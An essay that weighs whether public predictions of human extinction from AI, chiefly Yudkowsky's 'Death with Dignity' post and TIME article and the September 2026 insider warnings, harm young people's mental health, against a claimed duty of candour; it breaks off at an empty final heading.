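# Do public predictions of human extinction from AI harm young people's mental health, or is it an honest duty to state them?

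## The claim of harm and the duty to speak plainly

For about twenty years, a small group of researchers and writers has publicly argued that artificial intelligence will probably kill everyone once it far exceeds human ability. Critics say this prediction drives people, especially young people, into despair. Those who make it mostly answer that they believe it, and that anyone who does has a duty to tell others. The dispute is partly factual (does the message hurt people, and how many?) and partly ethical, and participants often shift between the two.

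A doom message here means a public statement that AI will probably, or almost certainly, kill all or nearly all people. A flat claim is a doom message that the speaker presents as fact or near-certainty. Distress means fear, grief or hopelessness that a person reports, whether or not a clinician would diagnose a disorder.

### Who makes the prediction, and how sure they are

The best-known person making flat predictions of human extinction from AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In a New York Times profile from September 2025, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, the journalist Kevin Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. That year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book whose title is its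 thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the argument about Yudkowsky's views took place on two online forums, LessWrong, which serves the rationalist community that grew up around his writing, and the EA Forum, which serves effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

Most people who warn about AI are far less sure. They state their estimates as p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and these span almost the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Roose puts his own figure at 5–10%. Currier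 (2025) quotes a Guardian article reporting that 2,778 surveyed AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction. These people are not all estimating the same event, since some mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses, and Yudkowsky now tells people to stop making them up, though he has not grown more hopeful.

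The subject reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.) Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many people seem to have heard Hubinger's estimate as a doom message, though strictly it wasn't one, since one chance in ten is far short of "probably".

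### How a message could do harm

LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He thought fear could focus people on finding solutions, but he objected to prophecies that persuade them no solution exists. In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport instead accuses AI firms of "doom trolling" that damages the mental health of tens of millions of people. He argues that a firm that believes its own warnings should stop building AI, and that a firm that doesn't believe them is exploiting people's anxiety. This argument is awkward for Anthropic but doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who wants the whole enterprise shut down.

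Every version of the accusation requires a young person to encounter the message, believe it, become distressed, and live worse as a result. The process can stop at any of these steps.

People can now easily come across predictions of human extinction from AI. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who saw the September warnings in her social media feed while walking home from her children's elementary school. Roose writes that Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan novel had already introduced large numbers of young people to his way of thinking.

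Belief is less automatic, since a reader may dismiss the prediction or believe it more strongly than the speaker does. Axios points out that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare the figure with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane.

The Decoder reproduces messages from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. One member wrote of "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. There is no reason to doubt them, but they were worried enough to join a campaign, a critic who calls their belief a "malicious ideology" selected their messages, and The Decoder doesn't give their ages. The messages show that such distress occurs, but not how common it is. Some people who hear predictions of extinction feel very little.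 In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* (2024), a former high school English teacher who joined MIRI's communications staff writes that apathy is the enemy he fights every day.

The last link, a worse life, is the hardest to judge. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, said he had heard from people who stopped saving for retirement because they were certain AI would kill them within 10–20 years, and from others who stopped because they expected AI to bring abundance. Stopping is therefore a sign that someone expects upheaval, and doom messages are only one source of that expectation. Whether it was a mistake also depends on whether the prediction is true. A student who drops a degree or a couple who give up the idea of children lose a great deal if the prediction is false, and perhaps little if it is right. But someone who refuses treatment for depression as pointless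 loses good years either way, and sleeplessness is bad whatever AI turns out to do. The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* adds that talk of extinction scares young people away from working in AI, though Yudkowsky would presumably count that as a benefit.

There are decent reasons to worry more about young people. They have more life at stake, and they are making the decisions about study, work and family that a belief in imminent death would distort most. They also have less power to act on the fear, since a sixteen-year-old mostly cannot vote, has no money to give and does not work at an AI company. And they have had less practice in judging experts. Adults have usually seen several confident authorities turn out wrong, which helps when one scientist says 99.99% and another calls the whole thing a fantasy. In a comment under Newport's essay, a reader just entering adulthood,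 only partly joking, hopes not to be "turned into gray goo" before drawing on a retirement account. None of this proves that young people suffer more, and having the most life at stake also gives them the strongest claim to hear about a threat to it.

### What the duty asks for

The duty of candour is the claimed obligation to volunteer what one believes about a grave danger. It goes further than the rule against lying, and its strictest defenders also forbid softening the message.

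Almost nobody in the dispute defends lying. The usual argument against it is that people have a right to decide about their own lives and cannot do so on false information. An EA Forum post, *Let the lie come into the world*, uses the example of someone who robs a bank, gives the money to a friend and says it came from a poker game. The friend may well be better off, but one who would have refused stolen money has lost the chance to do so. By the same reasoning, an adult who privately expects catastrophe but assures a worried teenager that everything will be fine has made a decision that belonged to the teenager.

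Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), define lying very broadly, to include hiding a belief whenever this predictably leaves others believing something false. They criticised people in AI safety who privately thought that progress towards human-level AI should stop but publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep building larger models subject to safety conditions. They singled out the researcher Paul Christiano for what they called the loudest silence. Christiano replied in a comment under the essay that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. Another commenter objected to the definition, arguing that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 as the achievable figure has not lied. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ, a governance worker, agreed that unstated beliefs make honesty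 harder for everyone else, but thought the words "lying" and "cowardice" were not quite right. Alfour softened his position somewhat in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, which allows for justified lies (to a murderer at the door, or to people prying into one's private life) but demands extremely high standards where human extinction is at issue.

Whether honesty requires people to volunteer predictions of extinction depends largely on whether silence counts as lying. If it does, everyone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction must say so, whatever the audience. Under the ordinary meaning of lying, which seems to me the better starting point, a teacher who expects extinction must not deny it when a pupil asks, but has no obligation to raise it in class. A duty to volunteer the prediction would then need a separate argument.

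The argument for speaking plainly is that people need to know about a danger before they can avert it. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI expects politicians to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. It wants to reach policymakers first, then their advisers, then the general public, because elected officials follow their voters. It also asks sympathisers to talk to friends and family. Leahy and Alfour add that each insider who keeps quiet makes those who speak look like a fringe. When Coxon resigned, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported.

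This is a strong argument for telling a senator, but it gets weaker the less power the listener has to act, and it gives little reason to tell a fifteen-year-old. The case for telling a fifteen-year-old has to rest on their right to make decisions about their own life.

MIRI gives three reasons for its bluntness: other organisations already offer a diluted version, audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them, and nothing short of "the full unvarnished message" will motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants. Soares takes up the second reason in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. He asks why its backers would request paperwork if they really thought everyone was going to die. People notice the mismatch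 and suspect another motive. Selective reassurance carries the same risk over a longer period. Once the public learns that experts said one thing in private and another at a hearing, it has reason to doubt them later, even when they truthfully say that things are under control.

Soares's evidence that bluntness works is the reception of his book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and Soares admits that he and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 each read the bill's failure as support for what they already thought. His evidence also concerns persuasion among prominent adults, so it does not show how the same statements affect a frightened nineteen-year-old.

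A rule against softening warnings about AI should also forbid exaggerating them. *Communications in Hard Mode*, written by a MIRI staff member, aims to sound as alarmed as the situation warrants "(and no more)", and to express uncertainty. A commenter replied that "if we build it we all die" fails this test, because experts disagree and the public deserves to hear that. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI speaks for itself and never claimed to represent a consensus. That is partly fair, but Leahy and Alfour count an omission as a lie when it predictably misleads. Applied evenly, their standard also rules out some predictions of extinction, because a newcomer who hears a flat claim with no mention of the disagreement may well conclude that the experts agree.

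### The doctor with bad news

Defenders of candour can appeal to medicine, where doctors now tell patients the truth far more often than they once did. A doctor who finds a fatal illness may not lie about it, should normally offer the diagnosis even if the patient doesn't ask exactly the right question, and may not make it so vague that the patient can't plan. These duties hold even when the news distresses the patient. The law allows a narrow exception, usually called therapeutic privilege. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court allowed a doctor to withhold information about a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, a test that sadness alone does not meet. The court also warned against using the exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor dislikes.

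So far the comparison with doctors favours the people who speak. But good doctors do much more than disclose. They find out how much the patient wants to know, which may be nothing, choose the moment, say what can still help, and come back the next day.

The comparison fails in two ways. A doctor's grim prognosis typically rests on many earlier patients with the same disease, and a second doctor will often confirm it. Superintelligence has no earlier cases, and the second opinions conflict. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves "a fair bit less than what it states", although the reviewer agrees with about half of what they say and thinks companies should not be building superintelligence at all. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, dismisses extinction as a story the AI industry itself has imposed.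 A doctor with a contested diagnosis would have to tell the patient that colleagues disagree.

The comparison with medicine also fails because the audiences differ. A patient has chosen to see a doctor, but a teenager scrolling through a feed has not asked for the news. The speaker cannot see who is listening, so cannot make an exception for the one person in a thousand whom the news would seriously harm. Critics cannot shield only the most fragile people either, because a rule of silence would keep the information from everyone else, including people who could do something about the danger. A public warning might help avert that danger, whereas a patient's distress rarely leads to a cure for anyone.

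### Honest and harmful at once

The claim of harm is compatible with the duty to speak plainly. A sincere, well-argued message can leave some readers unable to sleep, but their distress is not evidence that the message is false. The speaker may still have been right to publish it, though that does not justify ignoring those readers.

The duty also settles less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It requires people to state a belief, but it doesn't require them to state it to children, or specify the tone, the images, or what to say about hope and action. Speakers can change this framing without changing the belief. Soares makes a similar distinction. By cowardice he means the content of what people say, and he concedes that an arrogant or overconfident manner can cause a backlash. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed stable since 2022. That year he announced that MIRI's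 new strategy was to help people die with dignity. Three years later, Soares was telling much the same readers that "maybe we won't all die", that the time was ripe, and that officials were listening.

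## "Death with Dignity" (2022) and the forum threads on coping

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so survival was unattainable. The post drew more than 500 comments, and several readers later wrote guides to living with the expectation that everyone will die.

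### What Yudkowsky meant by dignity

Yudkowsky wanted people to carry on, although "death with dignity" ordinarily suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He worried that people who think the odds are terrible either lose the will to work or adopt an unlikely scheme and plan as if it will succeed, reasoning that everyone will die otherwise. He called the second response stepping out of reality.

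A summary on LessWrong, *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, lists three ways to keep going. You can change your psychology, which is hard. You can change your beliefs, by persuading yourself that something you do will make survival likely. Or you can change your goal to improving humanity's odds, as Yudkowsky proposed, which you can achieve even if humanity dies.

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 67% chance is about 2 to 1. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% (1 to 999) to 0.2% (2 to 998) also roughly doubles the odds, so it earns the same one bit as going from 50% to 67%. It feels like nothing because the gain is a tenth of a percentage point instead of seventeen points. Yudkowsky joked about projects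 that double the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%".

But ten bits of dignity, each a doubling of the odds of survival, would raise a 0.1% chance to slightly over 50%. Yudkowsky conceded that enough dignity might mean nobody dies, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

One commenter pointed out that maximising this measure can lead to bad choices. A coin flip between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives an average chance of 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But averaging the log-odds gives the equivalent of about 0.3%, so a person who maximised dignity would turn down the coin flip and take the guaranteed 0.5%, the lower overall chance of survival. Yudkowsky replied that dignity was a short-term guide, much as a sensible gambler stakes only part of the bankroll to keep playing. He agreed that only the actual probability matters in the long run. Dignity was therefore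 mainly a way to stay motivated, so it is fair to judge it by whether it motivates people.

The post is also gentler on its readers than its title suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that he had partly burned himself out when survival looked closer to 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard. He refused to hide his regret over the planet's death. He advised anyone who needed to break down to do it in private or with a trusted friend.

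### The joke at the end

In the last part of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers. When the reader presses him, he says that the only way to choose which world to live in is to work out what is true. But he also says that people who are moved by reassuring experts will probably be happier, and less disruptive, if they keep believing them.

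The post confused people. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed. He wrote that the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes and that the "0%" wasn't literal, but that Yudkowsky otherwise meant what he wrote. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. Not all of them shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. In a survey Bensinger had run a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who answered put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

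A commenter said they would count the post's April Fools' framing as a lie if Yudkowsky really thought things were that desperate. Yudkowsky answered that lies are intended to deceive, and that saying "I'm a teapot" to people who know better deceives no one. But some readers evidently didn't know better. One replied that the post might be a joke after all, and another, commenting under a later guide to coping, still described it as mostly an April Fools' joke. The commenter Vaniver called the framing a "collusion" between the writer and readers who would rather not believe him.

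That seems a fair description, and the device is somewhat like a doctor asking how much the patient wants to know. But Yudkowsky put this way out at the end, so readers who couldn't bear the news reached it only after reading that survival was unattainable.

Just before the joke, Yudkowsky answers an imaginary reader who asks whether it is unwise to talk this way when it may drive fools to desperation. He replies that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people and it hadn't worked. He thought humanity would come closer to surviving if people could discuss the danger openly, even if some of them did unhelpful things "after being driven mad by overhearing sane conversations". Earlier in the post, he rejects lying to keep spirits up, because deceived people won't cooperate later if a real chance appears.

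"Death with Dignity" makes an argument about strategy, in which people who react badly are mostly a danger to other people's plans. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss readers who do nothing rash but stop sleeping, and those are the readers his critics have in mind.

### How readers responded

A user called AI_WAIFU rejected the framing with an obscenity and wrote that, whatever the real odds, adopting dignified death as a goal was emotionally the same as giving up. AI_WAIFU didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for that goal, and suspected that something similar was true of other people. Mawrak went further, writing that someone doomed to fail has no motivation to work on the problem at all.

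Another commenter wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and asked for guidance on mental health. They guessed, without offering data, that the expectation of doom badly hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers. Portia, a climate activist, replied that her movement had faced the same problem. Members had become too depressed to act, so the movement set up training and task forces to prevent burnout, and asked people which kinds of work they could keep doing for another decade. She added that the hope that keeps people working doesn't require optimism.

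Others found the post motivating. A user called P. wrote that it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment, and that they planned to start with four days of thinking. Another user, Aditya, felt unable to keep leaving the matter to experts. Someone else felt calmer because the post was frank.

In reply to P., one commenter wrote that the post would strongly demotivate other people and that "we should realistically expect this post to cause psychological harm for some", but thought Yudkowsky was right to publish it because honest statements of belief were worth the harm. The commenter was more candid than Yudkowsky in treating the distress as a real loss. But this is an easy position for a bystander to take, and the commenter didn't suggest how to help the people who would be harmed.

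A MIRI colleague of Yudkowsky's advised readers to try several framings and keep whichever worked for them, since minds differ so much. The replies in the thread support this, as the same words left one person in tears, calmed another and led a third to a new career plan. Because people chose whether to comment, the replies don't show how common each reaction was, and few commenters gave their ages.

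The thread also shows how a flat claim can mislead a newcomer. A reader who had recognised Yudkowsky's name asked why everyone there agreed that AI would inevitably kill off humanity. The first answer was "We're not", followed by an explanation that an upvote needn't mean agreement. Another commenter put the chance of success at about 30%. The newcomer had taken one man's view, and the approval it received, as the view of the whole community, and might have gone on believing that if they hadn't asked.

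### Playing to your outs

Within two weeks, Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different framing in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as though one will come. Trying to limit the damage usually just delays the loss.

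Ladish accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to raise the log-odds of survival. He described his strategy as identical to Yudkowsky's but disliked the phrase "dying with dignity". A search for it brought up results about terminally ill patients ending their own lives, and he found that "dying" drowned out "dignity". He wanted to keep hope while facing the odds.

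Ladish also had some slight evidence that the tone mattered. He wrote in a comment that a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had damaged their motivation. The researcher was doing the work Yudkowsky wanted done, but this is a second-hand report about one person, and Ladish said he was unsure how large the effect was.

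Commenters objected mostly that the framing could encourage recklessness. They argued that Magic players know which cards are in their deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so someone who thinks they have found the only way may ruin others they haven't noticed. Commenters also argued that it is far easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a framing that inspires many sensible people and a few dangerous ones could do harm overall. One commenter suspected that readers liked Ladish's phrase because it was less depressing, and doubted that it would direct their work any better. Ladish answered that violent or crazy plans are nearly always stupid, and that too few people were trying to make good plans. He was confident that his framing helped him, but much less confident that it would help people in general.

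The objectors were right that nobody knows every way a catastrophe might be avoided, which also counts against Yudkowsky's certainty. Under his original post, some commenters argued that if alignment was going to fail, people should stop anyone from building the dangerous system. One of them thought that government policy, if tried seriously, had a better than even chance of working. Yudkowsky had written that even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Two years after the post, MIRI was campaigning for governments to shut down frontier AI development. That campaign may fail, but readers who despaired in April 2022 because they thought no plan remained did so before MIRI itself took up another one.

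### Advice on living with it

Ruby, a LessWrong writer, published the first general guide, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, in 2022. He observed that many people were suddenly much more worried, and he attributed this to both Yudkowsky's post and a run of impressive results from AI laboratories in the same fortnight. The episode is hard to use as a test of how doom messages affect people, because the AI results were frightening by themselves.

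Ruby told readers to form their own view of the evidence before panicking, to be gentle with themselves, and to take weeks or months over it if they needed to. He warned against rash action, especially irreversible political action taken alone. He was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky, but in a footnote that may be the most useful part of the guide for a frightened reader, he added that there was no consensus and that some people who disagreed hadn't posted recently.

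Forming your own view is hard. One layperson replied that they had followed the community for a long time and could give a basic explanation of the main technical problems, but still couldn't tell which experts to trust. As they understood it, most people on LessWrong thought they were going to die and ought to quit their job and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning. Others quickly corrected this, saying that grants were available, that plenty of useful work needed no such degree, and that nobody should take out loans because of opinions on a forum. One reply described Yudkowsky as a pessimistic outlier even among researchers close to his own community. This reader had come away from the candid predictions with a terrifying conclusion and no means of checking it, and several strangers had to supply the context.

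*Death and Desperation* expressed understanding of Yudkowsky's stance but raised concern about its effect on vulnerable members of the community, since violence looks more appealing to people who feel threatened and out of options. Yudkowsky had tried to discourage this in the original post by arguing that unethical schemes wouldn't save the world anyway. He also admitted that he had failed to teach some of his self-proclaimed fans the restraint he practised himself.

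*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023) gathered resources on keeping one's wellbeing and direction in the face of existential risk, and asked readers to suggest more. It noted that many people had already posted emotional strategies in response to Yudkowsky, and aimed to address feelings more directly than timelines or probabilities. A person can use such help without first settling whether the prediction is true. Offering it doesn't make a speaker less candid, since they can state the belief in full and also say where to find support. *Death with Awesomeness*, a less earnest response written two years after "Death with Dignity", complained that Yudkowsky had neglected fun.

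In *Here's the Exit* (2022), Valentine, another LessWrong writer, argued that much of the fear came from within the people who felt it and had become attached to AI, and that they should calm down before trying to think about the danger. If he was right, a doom message gives existing distress something to focus on, and some of those readers would otherwise have feared another catastrophe. A critic in the comments objected that he had presented one possible explanation as a universal truth, when people may have more than one reason to dread the end of the world. The objection is sound. Valentine's account may well fit some people, but it doesn't show that the others have nothing to fear.

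Ruby returned to the subject three years later with *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), because he thought his earlier advice was fine but incomplete. He compared his situation to having a terminally ill loved one, except that the patient was everyone, himself included. His main advice was acceptance, which he adapted from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments. He accepted his grief but still wanted to change the situation. He let the grief stay while he ate well, played with his child and worked, and he found that it faded more readily when he didn't fight it.

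Ruby thinks it is legitimate to feel better because your beliefs have become more accurate or because you have changed the world, but not because you believe something false or fill your attention with distractions so that you live as if you didn't believe in the danger. He calls himself a "Looker" and expects to stare at the danger somewhat more than is good for him.

That may be a reasonable choice for an adult who has thought about it for years, but it is risky as general advice, as Ruby partly sees. He suspects that people who can't think about anything else have a mental health problem on top of the justified fear, and he recommends exposure and response prevention. In this treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients face what frightens them without performing the rituals that usually bring relief. But someone who already checks the news about AI all night could easily mistake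 more checking for the treatment. Such a person needs a therapist to direct it, and probably needs to read less about AI in the meantime, which they can do without lying to themselves or anyone else.

Ruby feels tempted to raise his own p(doom), because a definite bad outcome can be easier to live with than an uncertain one, and because someone with no hope left has less to lose when bad news arrives. He also thinks that depression makes every prediction gloomier and that gloomy predictions deepen depression. He tries to resist both pressures, and wonders whether the chance of things going well might be 3% or 5%. For some speakers, then, a flat claim may be more comfortable than admitting doubt, and a duty of candour would require them to state that doubt as well.

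He had also become a father. He writes that he can't promise his daughter a good future and doesn't know whether she will reach adolescence. He quotes a letter his wife wrote to the baby, in which she admits she doesn't know whether they can offer her a good world, or one that will last much longer, but hopes they can offer her a good childhood.

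## The TIME article (2023) and the public quarrel over frightening people

In March 2023, Yudkowsky published his prediction in TIME magazine: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die." An open letter had just called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models, and he thought it asked for far too little.

Most readers of "Death with Dignity" had chosen to visit LessWrong, and they found hundreds of comments under the post, many from people who disagreed. TIME's readers saw the prediction without that debate, and they couldn't dismiss it as an April Fools' joke, as frightened readers of the earlier post could. A commenter on the EA Forum put the magazine's print readership at 1.6 million, and another noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing.

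In one respect the article was more hopeful than Yudkowsky had been a year earlier, when he called survival unattainable. In TIME he said that everyone would die if AI development went ahead, but he thought a ban could give humanity a chance, though no more than a chance. He wanted governments to halt large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war.

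### How the article uses children

Yudkowsky writes of the grief of seeing your daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she won't get to grow up. He argues that when insiders are talking about this, it is too late for political manoeuvring over a six-month pause. He imagines that if governments agreed to a shutdown, he and his partner would hold each other because the girl might now live. He says policymakers will accept such a large demand only if they realise that business as usual will kill their own children.

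If the prediction is right, none of this is unfair, since "everyone" includes children, and the story of a lost tooth makes that easier to grasp than a percentage does. Yudkowsky was writing for adults, who can vote or legislate. But a fourteen-year-old who reads the article is one of the children whose deaths it predicts. That reader learns that an adult is already grieving for someone like them, and that only governments can help.

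Yudkowsky's friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). This gave him a tiny flash of hope after twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously. He argued for candour because he thought people who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear how bad things were and what survival would take. "Death with Dignity" had described outsiders as people who might overhear a sane conversation and go mad. In the TIME article, he addressed them directly and treated honesty as a duty he owed them.

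One EA Forum commenter tested the article on four friends who had nothing to do with AI. The first couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favour slowing down drastically. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Neither sounds despairing, though the commenter had picked friends for being smart and reasonable. In the same thread, someone who had evidently been worried for a while wrote that the article had made them cry, and repeated its call to shut everything down.

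### The objection on LessWrong

A LessWrong commenter who works full-time on extinction risk from AI criticized the article for saying that everyone will die without mentioning uncertainty, which no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify. The commenter also said that the passage about the tooth would mislead a typical reader, because "the insider conversation" was really the grief of one insider's partner, and that insider's views were at the absolute extreme of the field.

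Nobody in this exchange accused Yudkowsky of saying something he didn't believe, but his article left readers with a false impression of what other experts think, which most of them had no easy way to check. He could have corrected it by adding a sentence saying that most researchers think extinction much less likely than he does. A gentler tone wouldn't have helped, so he could have kept the tooth, the grief and the word "everyone".

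Yudkowsky's policy demand made the omission more serious. The objector wrote that with stakes this high and proposals this drastic, being clear about your confidence "isn't optional". An EA Forum commenter argued that if doom is more than 99% likely without a shutdown, even a much greater risk of nuclear war may be worth accepting, but that if it is less than 20% likely, the plan is "absolutely insane". Readers deciding whether to support the plan therefore needed to know how unusual Yudkowsky's estimate was.

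Another LessWrong user asked whether the objector would also demand caveats from companies and politicians who talk as though people will still be alive after AGI. The objector said yes, at least from anyone who claimed to be certain that there was nothing to worry about. The other user then argued that the article probably brought the public closer to the truth. This user guessed that most people building AGI put the chance of extinction above about 5%, and said the public had no idea. The user had felt the same grief as Yudkowsky's household, over their own daughter, for two years.

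The double standard was worth pointing out, but the second argument has a flaw. If insiders usually put the chance of extinction at about 5%, a reader who once thought they saw no danger and now thinks they are nearly certain of extinction has moved in the right direction but ended up further from their actual view. Even this defender expected the article to do more harm than good, because so many people dislike Yudkowsky.

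A third commenter compared the article to warning your tribe about a lion in a bush, where you tell everyone to back away first and discuss the details later at the campfire. Others answered that avoiding extinction takes careful thought, and that the bush may contain things people need. A reader of TIME may stay afraid for years, whereas people who run from a bush soon find out whether there was a lion.

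### Critics who say that the fear does harm

LeCun and Chollet complained well before the warnings of September 2026. They were responding to the messages from PauseAI's chat server, and The Decoder reports that both compared believers in AI doom to apocalyptic cults. Chollet mainly objected that the prediction was false. He thought an AI takeover wasn't worth worrying about and that people would still need pensions. LeCun put more weight on the cruelty of telling people they are helpless, but he also complained that a few radicals with wealthy, frightened donors had too much influence over regulators. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which those regulators might restrain. Apart from the chat messages, their only evidence was what people had told Chollet.

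Andrew Ng, who founded the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, focuses more on motives. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, lists what people can gain by predicting extinction: attention, interest from investors who assume a technology that could destroy the world must be valuable, and a chance to push for rules that burden their competitors. He adds that people praised for a mild warning may make stronger ones, then feel obliged to stay consistent. This last point could apply to Yudkowsky, though the commercial motives plainly don't.

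Ng admits that it is hard to guess why any particular person speaks, and he declares his own loyalty to the AI community and open-source software. His only evidence of harm is a reference to his earlier letter about young people avoiding work in AI. Losing recruits harms the field, but that is different from a young person becoming depressed.

Newport wrote about "doom trolling" in June 2026 in response to an Anthropic report on AI that improves itself. He compares the report to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. His main charge is hypocrisy, but he also thinks the danger is unreal, because he believes companies can build very useful AI products without heading towards catastrophe. He runs no AI company, so he has less at stake than LeCun or Ng, but he gives no source in the essay for his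 figure of tens of millions of people harmed.

A reader replied that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew their business was dangerous and hid the danger. The comparison is a good one, because a company that builds something it believes could kill everyone does wrong by building it and would do worse by also keeping quiet. Newport's argument is therefore a much better reason for companies to stop building the technology than to stop warning people about it.

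### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by about 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. His reason was that researchers who see the hazards carry on anyway, believing that a competitor will move faster if they stop.

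Some sceptics see talk of extinction as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", and his finances mostly support his denial. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also told her that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

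Hubinger backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and didn't explain how extinction would come about.

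Much of this was missing from the headlines, and even a careful speaker can't control which qualifications reach the public. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* is typical in giving the number but not the low present risk. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the figure as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition Hubinger's sentence doesn't include.

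Other insiders backed the two men. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, found senior employees generally more concerned than junior ones. Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused in 2023 of the most conspicuous silence, now wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

By then, Yudkowsky's phrase "the insider conversation" was less of an exaggeration. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Even so, Coxon and Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, whereas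 Yudkowsky had written that it will.

### What the sceptics answered

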